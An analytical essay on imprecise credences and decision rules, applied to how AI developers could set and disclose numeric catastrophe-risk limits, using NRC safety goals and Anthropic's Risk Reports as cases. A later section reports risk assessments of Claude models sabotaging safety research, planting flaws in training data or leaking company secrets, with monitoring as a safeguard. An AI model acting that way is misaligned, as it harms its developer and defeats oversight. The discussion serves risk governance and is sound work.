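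Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proved that the method works for any range, provided you are sure you will remember your first choice and choose rationally the second time. He also proved that, under these conditions, E-admissibility and maximality can still permit both refusals even if you think ahead.

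Γ-maximin also has problems, however. Elga notes that it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley's deeper objection, in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019), is that the rule always ranks every option. One reason for having imprecise credences was to leave some comparisons open.

Other philosophers have designed new theories that condemn refusing both bets:

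- Sud (2013) tells you to avoid any act that belongs to a sequence no probability in your set would recommend. Refusing A belongs to such a sequence, because you might go on to refuse B, so you must accept A.
- Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, has you identify with one probability in your set when you act. You can change which one, but you rarely would between two bets offered moments apart.
- Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, holds that if some probabilities in your set permit an act and others don't, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Refusing A is indeterminate and so is refusing B, but refusing both is definitely wrong, because no probability permits it.

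Sud also devised a more elaborate series of choices that he thinks poses a harder problem for believers in imprecise credences. Under Rinard's theory, a board that asked whether it may release a model would often get neither a yes nor a no.

Bradley shows that all three theories also rule out the choices many people make with Ellsberg's urn. He imagines two draws, with the ball replaced in between, and people who prefer the bet with known odds each time. No single probability supports both choices, so theories that rule out refusing Elga's bets for that reason must rule out these choices too. But allowing for them was one of the main motives for imprecise credences. Γ-maximin with foresight handles both cases, and Bradley points out that no theory based on precise credences can justify the urn choices. He thinks it is still an open question what counts as success in such decisions.

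Bradley and Katie Steele reply more simply that a good rule must never force you to give up a sure gain but may allow you to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared. Take a woman who can't compare a job in Leeds with a very different one in Cornwall, even if the Leeds job comes with an extra £1,000. She could give up the Leeds job and the £1,000 for the Cornwall job, and then swap that for the Leeds job without the £1,000. Each swap seems permissible, yet together they cost her £1,000. Few people would conclude that she must have had an exact exchange rate between the two jobs.

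### Dilation

Imprecise credences also respond to evidence in ways that seem odd. In Roger White's best-known example, a friend can see what the stranger will take out of the bag next. She paints over the markings on a fair coin so you can't tell which side is heads. She writes "toothpaste" or "not toothpaste", whichever is true, on the heads side, and the other phrase on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "toothpaste" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

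Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. The coin shows "toothpaste" if the next object is toothpaste and the coin landed heads, or if it isn't toothpaste and the coin landed tails. If x is the probability that the next object is toothpaste, Bayes' theorem gives

P(heads | "toothpaste" is showing) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x.

Your range for x is 10% to 80%, so your credence in heads is now 10% to 80% too. If the coin had shown "not toothpaste", your credence in heads would have been 1 − x, or 20% to 90%. Decision theorists call this widening dilation, and here it happens whichever side lands up.

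White thinks this is irrational, because the writing seems to give you no evidence about how the coin landed. He also argues that if you know your credence will be imprecise in a minute, it should be imprecise already. Defenders reply that the writing is relevant. If you were sure that the next object was toothpaste, seeing "toothpaste" would prove that the coin had landed heads. The writing is irrelevant only if x is exactly 50%, and you don't believe that it is. They also point out that for every member of your credal set, the expected future credence equals the present one. A member that would move to 80% after one result would move to 20% after the other, which averages to 50%.

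Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, compares two principles for deferring to your future self when your credences are imprecise. He argues that if you are certain to update by the standard rule, you should follow the stricter principle.

Dilation can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose a bet on heads wins you $15 or loses you $10. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 and you would accept it. After you look, its worst expected value is −$7.50 or −$5, depending on the result, and under Γ-maximin you would refuse it. If you had to look before deciding, you would pay up to $2.50 to avoid looking. A developer that followed this rule could have a similar reason to avoid a safety test, which is strange for a rule meant to be cautious.

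### Belief inertia

A very wide range can also fail to narrow when evidence comes in, though some wide ranges do narrow. In the earlier test of a company's two safeguards, a model always passes if at least one is sound and passes 5% of the time if both have a hole. Suppose the company starts with a range of 1% to 99% for the chance that both have a hole. The top of the range falls to 83% if the model passes one test, to 20% if it passes a second, independent test, and to about 1.2% if it passes a third.

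A range of 0% to 100% stays the same after any number of passes, which is called belief inertia. Under Bayes' theorem, a probability of 100% remains 100% after every pass. Removing 100% from the set doesn't prevent this if the set still has members as close to 100% as you like, because some of them will still be close to 100% after a thousand passes.

The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia for some cases, such as a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that Joyce can't confine it to those cases. Joyce wants a credal set to include every probability function compatible with the evidence. Someone with no evidence yet would therefore have to start with almost every probability function, and almost all of their beliefs would then stay the same as they gathered evidence.

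Walley was less worried, since he thought the full range was a trivial state of mind and that a slightly narrower one could lead to reasonable conclusions. Rinard has argued that nobody should start with the full range. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

According to Vallinder, we can escape inertia only by accepting that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective. This weakens the case for imprecision, because part of its appeal was that a range seemed to follow from the evidence and so to be less arbitrary than a single number. If a company publishes a range of 1% to 99%, a rival with the same evidence could have chosen different endpoints.

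### A separate probability for betting

Philippe Smets, a researcher on reasoning under uncertainty, thought belief and action should be handled separately. On his view, people have beliefs at a "credal" level, where they can leave questions open. They make decisions at a "pignistic" level (from the Latin *pignus*, a wager), where they need a single probability for each outcome.

Smets described beliefs as weights on sets of outcomes, much like Lohn's Belief measure for AI risk. In Lohn's example of the half-seen die, the evidence puts a weight of 1/6 on a star and 2/6 on a blank. The other 3/6 is on "a star or a blank", and the evidence doesn't show how to divide it between the two. When you have to bet, Smets's method divides that weight equally, so the betting probability of a star is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, about 42%.

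An example from Smets and Robert Kennes (1994) shows why Smets kept the two levels separate. A crime boss uses a fair random method to decide whether to send a woman or a man to commit a murder. The only woman is Mary. The men are Peter and Paul, and you have no idea how he would choose between the men. The betting probabilities are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man. You then learn that Peter has a perfect alibi. Updating the betting probabilities by Bayes' theorem would give 2/3 for Mary and 1/3 for Paul. Smets updates the underlying beliefs instead, so the weight of 1/2 on "Peter or Paul" passes to Paul, and the new betting probabilities are 1/2 each.

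Someone who bets this way will accept at least one of Elga's bets, because the same probability applies to both. But when there are only two outcomes, the betting probability is the midpoint between Belief and Plausibility, so Elga could object again that thin evidence can't justify an exact price. Smets could answer that choosing an exact price is a decision and doesn't commit the bettor to an exact belief.

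The betting probability also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose a company's evidence puts a weight of 0.01% on a catastrophe within a year and 98% on no catastrophe, and leaves the other 1.99% undivided. The company's break-even probability is about 0.2%.

| How the company lists the outcomes | Betting probability of catastrophe | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1.0% | Hold back |
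| Catastrophe in each of 12 months; no catastrophe | 1.8% | Hold back |
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe, split by the month in which staff finish a security review | 0.16% | Release |

Smets answered that the list should match the stakes, with a separate outcome for each thing you could bet on separately. That favours the first row if the only thing at stake is whether a catastrophe happens. But in most real decisions the size of the catastrophe and of the release's benefits also matters, so someone still has to decide which differences should count as separate outcomes.

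Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* presents a related view without a formula. It builds on Moss's theory and argues that identifying with a precise credence means accepting a claim about probabilities, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence while preparing the defence. A company that releases a model may therefore have accepted a figure below 0.2% for that decision without believing it, and could accept a different figure next time.

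Both views give advocates of numeric limits a single probability for a decision, but that probability is a risk estimate, not a limit. The company also forms it when it has to act. If nobody has yet listed the outcomes or accepted a figure, the company has nothing to disclose.

### What this means for developers

If Elga is right, a company with only a range of probabilities falls short of perfect rationality, but it still has no hidden number to disclose. Elga also allows that the same evidence may permit several precise credences. One company could put the risk at 0.05% and another at 1%, on opposite sides of a break-even probability of 0.2%, without either making a mistake. So even outsiders with all the evidence would have to ask each company for its figure.

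If Elga is wrong, a company may rationally have a range of risk estimates, but this excuses it only from giving a single estimate. Its limit comes from its values, so a company that can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 2% can still say that it would refuse anything above 0.2%. To defend having no limit, it would have to say that, like the woman with two jobs, it can't compare the outcomes.

Developers will rarely face exactly Elga's bets, because B has to pay out when A loses, and no bet pays out after human extinction. But they do make successive decisions about the same danger. The company that followed Γ-maximin, for example, held its model back and then turned down the examination of its safeguards. It could have avoided this inconsistency by planning how it would treat the range in every decision about that model.

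Elga objected that Sally loses nothing by breaking a plan. A company that breaks a published plan does lose something, because customers, staff and regulators can see that it broke its word. Publishing a limit therefore gives a company a reason to keep to it, even if the company had no limit before it wrote one down.

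## Numeric limits when the probability is a range

Because a company chooses its limit, it can set one of exactly 0.1% even if it knows only that the risk of a release is between 0.01% and 2%. Similarly, an engineer can give a bridge a weight limit of exactly 10 tonnes even if some drivers know only that their lorries weigh between 9 and 12 tonnes. The limit is still exact, though those drivers can't be sure whether they may cross.

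In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then estimates likelihoods and compares them with the criteria. A company that works in this order has a limit before it has any estimate.

A range is harder to compare with a limit than a single probability. If the limit is 0.1%, the lower end of the company's range is below it and the upper end is above it. To decide, the company also needs a rule for which figure to compare with the limit.

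### Comparison rules

The simplest rules use one end of the range. A company that uses the upper end releases a model only if the highest figure is within the limit. If the limit is the break-even probability and holding back is safe, this rule gives the same answer as Γ-maximin. A company that uses the lower end needs only the lowest figure to be within the limit, however high the others are.

Other rules require the company to give each figure a weight. Suppose its analysts put 90% of the weight on 0.01% and 10% on 2%. The mean is

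0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.209%,

or about 0.21%, which is over the limit. The median, the figure with half the weight on either side, is 0.01% and passes easily.

| Comparison rule | Figure compared with the limit | Result with a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.01% | Release |
| Median | 0.01% | Release |
| Mean | 0.21% | Hold back |
| Upper end | 2% | Hold back |

A board that used the upper end would have to raise its published limit twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, to release this model. It could also release the model by switching to the median, without changing the limit.

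A lower limit doesn't necessarily make a company more cautious. Suppose one company has a limit of 0.1% and applies it to the median, while another has a limit of 0.2% and applies it to the mean. The first company looks twice as strict, but it would release this model and the second would not. For a better-understood model, with 90% of the weight on 0.15% and 10% on 0.2%, the median is 0.15% and the mean is 0.155%, so the first company would hold the model back and the second would release it.

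The mean is the right figure for a company that decides by expected value, because it can treat the average of its estimates as a single estimate. But the mean depends heavily on the weight given to the worst estimate, and that weight may be the hardest number to justify. In the example, about 96% of the mean comes from the 2% estimate. If the analysts gave that estimate a weight of 4% instead of 10%, the mean would fall to about 0.09% and the model would pass.

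The median is less sensitive than the mean to one analyst's extreme estimate, but it also doesn't reflect how high the highest figures are. If the upper figure were 50% instead of 2%, the mean would rise to about 5% and the median would still be 0.01%. The forecasters' estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor cited were also medians, so they would have been the same however high the most worried forecasters' estimates were.

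This choice also arises when a company surveys experts. Campos and colleagues suggest surveys as a way to turn a risk tolerance into practical tests. For example, experts could identify the hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised criminals' chances of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Experts will disagree, so someone has to combine their answers. If five experts estimate a risk at 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.5% and 2%, the median is 0.05%, which is below a 0.1% limit, and the mean is about 0.5%, which is above it.

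If the company has only a range, with no weights, it can't calculate a mean or a median. It can still use either end of the range, or a mixture of the two, as under the Hurwicz rule.

### The NRC's answer to "how safe is safe enough?"

In the 1980s, American nuclear regulators had to compare numeric limits with very uncertain estimates. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required them to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress left them to decide what that meant. At first nobody could calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident, so engineers made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents to put an upper bound on the harm.

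According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, regulators who approved plants in this way did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" and did not quantify the remaining risk that was "implicitly being accepted". Advocates of numeric limits for AI use almost the same words, but Nourbakhsh is describing an unmeasured risk, not a hidden limit. Nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the main American type of reactor until 1975, so the regulators could hardly have had an undisclosed figure.

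In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That May, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for numeric safety goals. The committee accepted that risks were hard to quantify and that decisions would often rest mainly on engineering judgement, but thought numbers would provide a yardstick for that judgement. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry later recommended that the agency explain its safety objectives better, and the NRC agreed to write an explicit policy.

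The committee proposed a trial set of goals in 1980. It considered setting the criteria mainly a social and political task and estimating the risks a technical one. For each kind of risk, it proposed a ceiling above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower figure as the goal. It applied these figures to expected values, which are weighted averages and so take some account of uncertainty.

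The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, said its proposed limits were for mean estimates and that higher limits would be appropriate for more conservative estimates. A limit that is right for the mean is too strict for the upper end of the range. Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested leaving a wide gap between the ceiling and the figure designers aimed for, to allow for errors in the estimates.

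After a two-year trial, the NRC issued its final policy in August 1986, with two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should not add significantly to any individual's risk of death or ill health. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC measures progress towards these goals with its two numeric objectives, the 0.1% caps on added risk. These cover accidental deaths among people living within a mile of a plant and cancer deaths among people living within ten miles.

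The NRC chose to compare the mean with these objectives. The commissioners added that using a mean did not remove the need to understand the uncertainty behind it, since there had been so few severe accidents. They wanted staff to consider how widely the estimates varied and which physical processes caused most of the variation. Staff also had to support the calculations with ordinary engineering arguments and require several layers of protection. The commissioners left decision-makers to judge how much to trust the estimates.

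During the trial, staff checked a few earlier regulatory decisions against the goals and found them generally consistent. But the NRC history reports that this finding depended on how staff applied the goals and viewed the uncertainties.

The 1983 version of the NRC's policy also excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks, though the NRC intended to keep them very low by other means. A similar exclusion for AI would leave out every catastrophe that begins with terrorists misusing a model.

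A plant had to comply with NRC regulations whether or not it met the goals, and the goals could not be the only basis for a licensing decision. In June 1990 the commissioners told staff to use the goals to judge regulations in general, not to license individual plants. They thought the estimates were still too uncertain for numeric objectives to serve as licensing requirements, and called adequate protection "a case by case finding". A 1998 NRC paper notes that the commissioners also told staff that month to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", an instruction that is not in the policy statement.

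In the memo *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the agency's executive director, Travers (2001), says the policy's main influence is on the guidelines for improving existing plants. Under those guidelines, a change that reduces the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as a substantial gain in safety. Staff then consider whether the gain justifies the cost.

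The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined precise limits with very uncertain risk estimates, but it kept the limits advisory. It also had a detailed method for estimating reactor risk, and AI developers have no method as good. This experience supports proposals like that of Koessler and colleagues, who want limits to inform decisions about AI, more than it supports a strict ban on exceeding a numeric limit.

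### Requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher

The comparison rules so far don't depend on how much is at stake. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) argues that they should. He imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat about how likely the fumes are to reach the fields, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 fairly summarizes their views, and approves the factory.

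The factory project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same site. The danger now is that its pollen will reach ordinary maize. The probability is the same, because it depends on the same weather, but the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times greater. If the governor decides by expected value, he must approve this project too. He hesitates because he isn't sure enough of the estimate to rely on it when so much is at stake, and Hill thinks his hesitation is reasonable.

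Hill turns the story into a pair of bets on an urn that holds a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows that between one and 10,000 of the balls are red. His advisers, who haven't counted them, estimate that at most ten are red. The small bet wins $10,000 if he draws a blue ball and loses $1 million if he draws a red one. In the large bet, both amounts are a thousand times larger.

If ten balls are red, the small bet has an expected value of $9,989.90. If 10,000 are red, its expected value is −$100. The governor may accept the small bet on his advisers' word and refuse the large one because there could be 10,000 red balls. Someone who used a single probability, or applied Γ-maximin to a single range, could not make both choices, because making a bet a thousand times bigger multiplies its expected value by a thousand and can't turn a gain into a loss.

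To allow for such choices, Hill represents a person's beliefs as a series of ranges, each inside the next. For example, test data might give a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.05% for the probability that a reactor part fails under extreme conditions, and a 99% interval of 0.005% to 0.065%. An engineer can be more confident in the wider range because it rules out less. A "cautiousness coefficient" sets how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and the decision-maker applies a rule such as Γ-maximin to the range held with that much confidence.

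Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), apply this approach to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which already attaches levels of confidence to many of its probability ranges. They argue that scientists should judge how much confidence the evidence supports, but that how much confidence a decision requires is a value judgement for the people it affects. (Bradley here is Richard Bradley, not the Seamus Bradley who wrote about Elga's bets.)

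A panel that reports only one range may therefore seem to make that value judgement for its readers. Bradley and colleagues would like panels to report several ranges where they can. For example, a panel might say that the chance of more than 6°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is below 10% with medium confidence and below 20% with high confidence.

AI developers could report risks in the same way. For the model with two safeguards, the company's analysts might give three ranges for the probability that both have a hole. For the narrowest range, they would assume that the safeguards are independent apart from their shared component. For the widest, they would allow any connection between them.

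| Confidence | Probability that both safeguards have a hole | Upper end against a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 0.05% | Passes |
| Medium | 0.03% to 0.09% | Passes |
| High | 0.01% to 2% | Fails |

The company must decide whether to run a pilot with one bank and whether to release the model to the public. The pilot would gain £10,000 if all goes well and lose £10 million if both safeguards have a hole. For the public release, the gain would be £10 billion and the loss £10 trillion. The loss is a thousand times the gain in both cases, so both have a break-even probability of about 0.1%. If the company requires medium confidence for the pilot and high confidence for the public release, it should run the pilot but not release the model.

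The company can fully explain these decisions by publishing its limit, its probability ranges and the confidence it requires at each level of stakes. The decisions would seem inconsistent only to an observer who assumed that the company had a single probability in mind. With the same limit and evidence, a bolder company might require only medium confidence for both decisions and release the model to the public.

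The approach is harder to use when two companies mean different things by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that confidence, unlike probability, has no common scale, and call developing one a major challenge. Critics have advised the climate panel against adopting a later version of their proposal, which Bradley, Helgeson and Hill defend in a reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025).

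Ranges are also a problem when the stakes are very high, because the range that analysts can give with very high confidence may be too wide to be useful. If a company required near certainty about the risk of human extinction, the upper end of its range might be close to 100%, and it could never release anything. If it required less, it would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate when everyone's life is at stake. People outside the company have as much interest in that choice as in the limit itself.

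### The revised argument

Campos and colleagues infer a developer's risk tolerance from its safeguards. But if a developer has only a range of probability estimates and its limit falls within that range, the limit alone can't have determined whether it went ahead. The argument must therefore include a rule for comparing the range with the limit. A developer that proceeds has applied some limit and some such rule, and outsiders can ask it for both.

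Under this version of the argument, a developer that says the risk is too uncertain for a single number can still set numeric limits. For example, it could publish a range of 0.01% to 2% and promise not to release a model if the mean of its experts' estimates is above 0.1%. It could also set a limit, such as 1%, on the upper end of its high-confidence range, so that it wouldn't release a model when the mean is low but disaster is still a serious possibility.

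Outsiders need to know both the limit and which figure from the range the developer compares with it. If they ask only for the limit, a developer can publish a strict one and apply it to the median or the lower end. They also can't work out the limit and the figure from the developer's decision. If a developer puts 90% of the weight on a probability of 0.01% and 10% on 2%, and releases the model, it could have a limit of 0.1% and use the median, a limit of 0.3% and use the mean, or a limit of 5% and use the upper end.

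The revised argument still doesn't cover a company that only worked through a checklist of safeguards. Advocates can ask such a company to adopt a limit and a comparison rule, but they can't say it has already applied them.

### Deciding case by case

The revised argument must also address people who considered the danger but deny using any such pair. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company decides on each model after reading its safety report and questioning her staff, and says every case is different. Fischhoff would partly sympathize, since he thinks no reasonable person would want to run their own life by a rigid level of acceptable risk. He also quotes a US Environmental Protection Agency list of factors that can affect whether a risk is acceptable, including how certain and severe the risk is, whether the harm is reversible, whether people chose the risk or are compensated for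 it, and what the alternatives are.

An advocate could ask her whether she would have released the latest model if all her analysts had put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. If she says no, there was some level of risk she would have refused in this case. The advocate could then ask about 5%, or about a 10% chance that the risk is 50%, and her answers would narrow down the pairs that fit.

But some pair will fit almost any single decision, including one she made by tossing a coin. So finding a pair that fits doesn't show that she used it. She may have worked out her answers only when the advocate asked.

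*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) models people in this position. Their preferences are indeterminate when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. They still have to choose, and one strategy is to use only the beliefs they hold with enough confidence. If the chief executive adopts that strategy, she will have part of a comparison rule from then on, but it would be wrong to say she was already using it.

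A series of decisions is a better test. Suppose that in March she releases the model after putting 90% of the weight on a risk of 0.01% and 10% on a risk of 2%. In June she holds back another model after putting 90% of the weight on 0.01% and 10% on 1%. The June range has the same lower end and median as the March one, but its mean and upper end are lower. No fixed limit, under any of the four rules, would allow the March release and forbid the June one.

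She might have a good explanation, such as that the June model was less useful or that the harm it could cause was harder to reverse. She can then say how much these differences matter, which would give outsiders something like a set of limits for different circumstances. If she has no explanation, she was right that her decisions didn't follow a single pair, but that is a weak defence, because she exposed the public to the greater of two risks and can't say why.

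An organization can also decide case by case and still have a numeric limit. The NRC made a separate finding of adequate protection for each plant, and used its safety goals to judge whether its regulations were strict enough for plants in general. An AI company could similarly let its chief executive judge each release individually, then check every year whether the total risk from all its releases stayed within a published limit.

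## Does leaving the number unstated hide the choice?

A company can hide a limit only if it has one. The fifth premise assumes that every developer that goes ahead has a limit, and the sixth is that the developer must publish it. Alder, Birch and Cedar are three hypothetical developers that have not published a number.

Alder's board has voted never to release a model with more than a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it keeps that figure private on its lawyers' advice. Birch's directors have never discussed how much risk they would accept, and they release a model once the engineers have finished a checklist of safeguards. Cedar has no figure either, but it publishes a long account of the dangers it considered, the evidence on each, the benefits it expects, and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

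| Developer | Risk estimate | Risk limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A number, kept private | 0.5%, kept private | Kept private |
| Birch | None | None | None beyond the checklist |
| Cedar | In words, published | No number | Published |

The fifth premise is true of Alder but not of Birch or Cedar. Nobody at Birch made the choice, though Birch may still hide that from people who assume that any company building such models must have thought about the question. Cedar's readers can see the choice and argue with it, but they will find it harder to check whether Cedar was as strict in June as in March.

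Alder and Birch look alike to outsiders, who could tell them apart by asking whether the board has set a limit. Alder could answer truthfully without giving the figure. An advocate who wants to expose unexamined choices would learn a good deal from the answer alone.

### Who is in the dark

Like the public, a company's board may not know the number. If Alder's analysts put a risk at 0.4% and their summary for the board calls it "low", the directors vote without knowing how close the risk is to their own limit. One director may take "low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 250. The board could then approve the release unanimously without the directors learning that they disagreed about the size of the risk.

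In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

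This is the best case for saying that words hide something from the decision-makers themselves, but it concerns the estimate of the danger. Asking the analysts for numbers would have exposed their disagreement about that estimate without uncovering a risk limit.

People inside a company may also see much more than the public does. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, other staff receive a version with few redactions, and the public version has to disclose that each redaction exists. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The policy doesn't require the report to quantify the risks or the benefits.

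### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's reports resemble Cedar's. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run in October 2025. It covered the chance that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or planting flaws in future models' training data. It left out deliberate misuse by people.

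Anthropic (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It went through nine routes to disaster and explained how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and the company's monitoring. It felt least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, which it also considered the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

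According to the document, the staff gave no number because they did not understand the routes well enough to "reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". This is a fair reason not to publish a single agreed estimate, but they could have published a range or each person's own figure. Disagreement about the estimate also doesn't justify having no limit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) interprets the rating to mean that the models do not pose a "significant risk" of such actions, which replaces one undefined phrase with another.

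When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it announced that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first of them, *Risk Report* (2026), gave its overall ratings in words: "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for known types of chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new types of chemical and biological weapons.

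The company's ratings for misaligned behaviour have since changed several times.

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low (corrected from "low") |
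| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

The April rating, from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), ranks the new model above the old ones without giving the size of the gap. In the June correction, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of the document that accompanied a model's release, to match a later section. The company evidently treats the two phrases as different levels, but a reader can't tell whether they differ by a factor of two or a hundred.

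### What the August report adds

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low". The change followed a series of cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported. A long review by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the company reached its verdict. The report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides misalignment into kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

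risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

This is an expected value calculation, but Anthropic states the terms in words. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected "very unlikely" and says the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" to mean 55% to 75%, which leaves 25% to 45% of the harm. Multiplying the probability by the remaining share gives 0.025% to 2.25%, a ninetyfold range that doesn't yet include uncertainty about how bad the harm would be.

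Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, also describes the change as a precaution that the formal reasoning did not require. It is therefore unclear whether the company thinks a catastrophe has become more likely or has the same central estimate with a wider range around it. The difference matters if the company compares the upper end of its range with a limit.

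thezvi found an inconsistency in the reasoning without needing any numbers. The report treats misalignment that someone engineers on purpose as a separate part of the total, and rates that part "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the arguments could not have supported "very low" overall. He would have been inclined to call the risk "medium", and he didn't think that "very low", "low" and "medium" had strict definitions.

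The August report does give figures for one danger, an attack with a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. The totals he reports are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which fits about ten groups.

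So Anthropic can publish an estimate even when its range spans a factor of 400. But these figures are for the attack itself, and a decision about Claude depends on how much Claude adds to the risk. The report also estimates that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. An event ten times as bad, at the high end of Anthropic's estimates (about 0.2% a year), would imply roughly twice that damage. Anthropic rates its biological risk as "low, but not negligible", so it presumably thinks its models contribute only a small part of the danger. Readers need to know the size of that part to judge whether "low" is fair.

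### Weighing the risks against the benefits

In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it had in mind come from staying among the leading developers, where it can put extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments about what AI can do. Its examples include discounts of at least 70% for non-profits and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks.

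Anthropic says that it passes the test, which implies that the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even point. But it gives no figures for the probability, these benefits or the loss, so a reader can't weigh the benefits against the risks. By building powerful models, Anthropic may also help other developers build their own sooner, and it writes that it isn't obvious whether faster development raises or lowers the overall risk. The cost-benefit test is hard to check because this effect is one of its larger terms and could belong on either side.

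The company added that its discussion of benefits would matter more if the risks rose. In August it reported that they had risen, and it again concluded that it passed the test. It acknowledged that this could change as its systems became more capable, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The August list of benefits includes Anthropic's cautious handling of Mythos Preview and its support for some safety laws. thezvi sees merit in several items but says the company obviously can't be objective about the result.

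### What a reader can infer

Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly, so a reader can infer that the company's limit on risk is at least "low". A reader can't infer an upper bound, because Anthropic has not published a case in which it judged a risk too high and stopped. The company uses Model 2 internally and doesn't plan to release it, but that decision may have nothing to do with risk, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release.

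Readers also can't tell whether a rating of "medium" would make Anthropic stop, or whether "low" means the same for sabotage as for biological weapons. They can't rule out that the company has a private number. In February it said that staff sometimes make rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which threats to prioritise. A company can make such estimates without setting a limit, but if Anthropic used them in its assessments and published only the verbal ratings, it would be a little like Alder.

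Even so, outsiders have been able to find mistakes because the reasoning was published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR had also seen some unpublished material and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

Anthropic has also corrected itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August. Anthropic then changed its February rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low". If it had only promised to keep the risk below 0.1%, no one would have learned from that promise that the filters were off.

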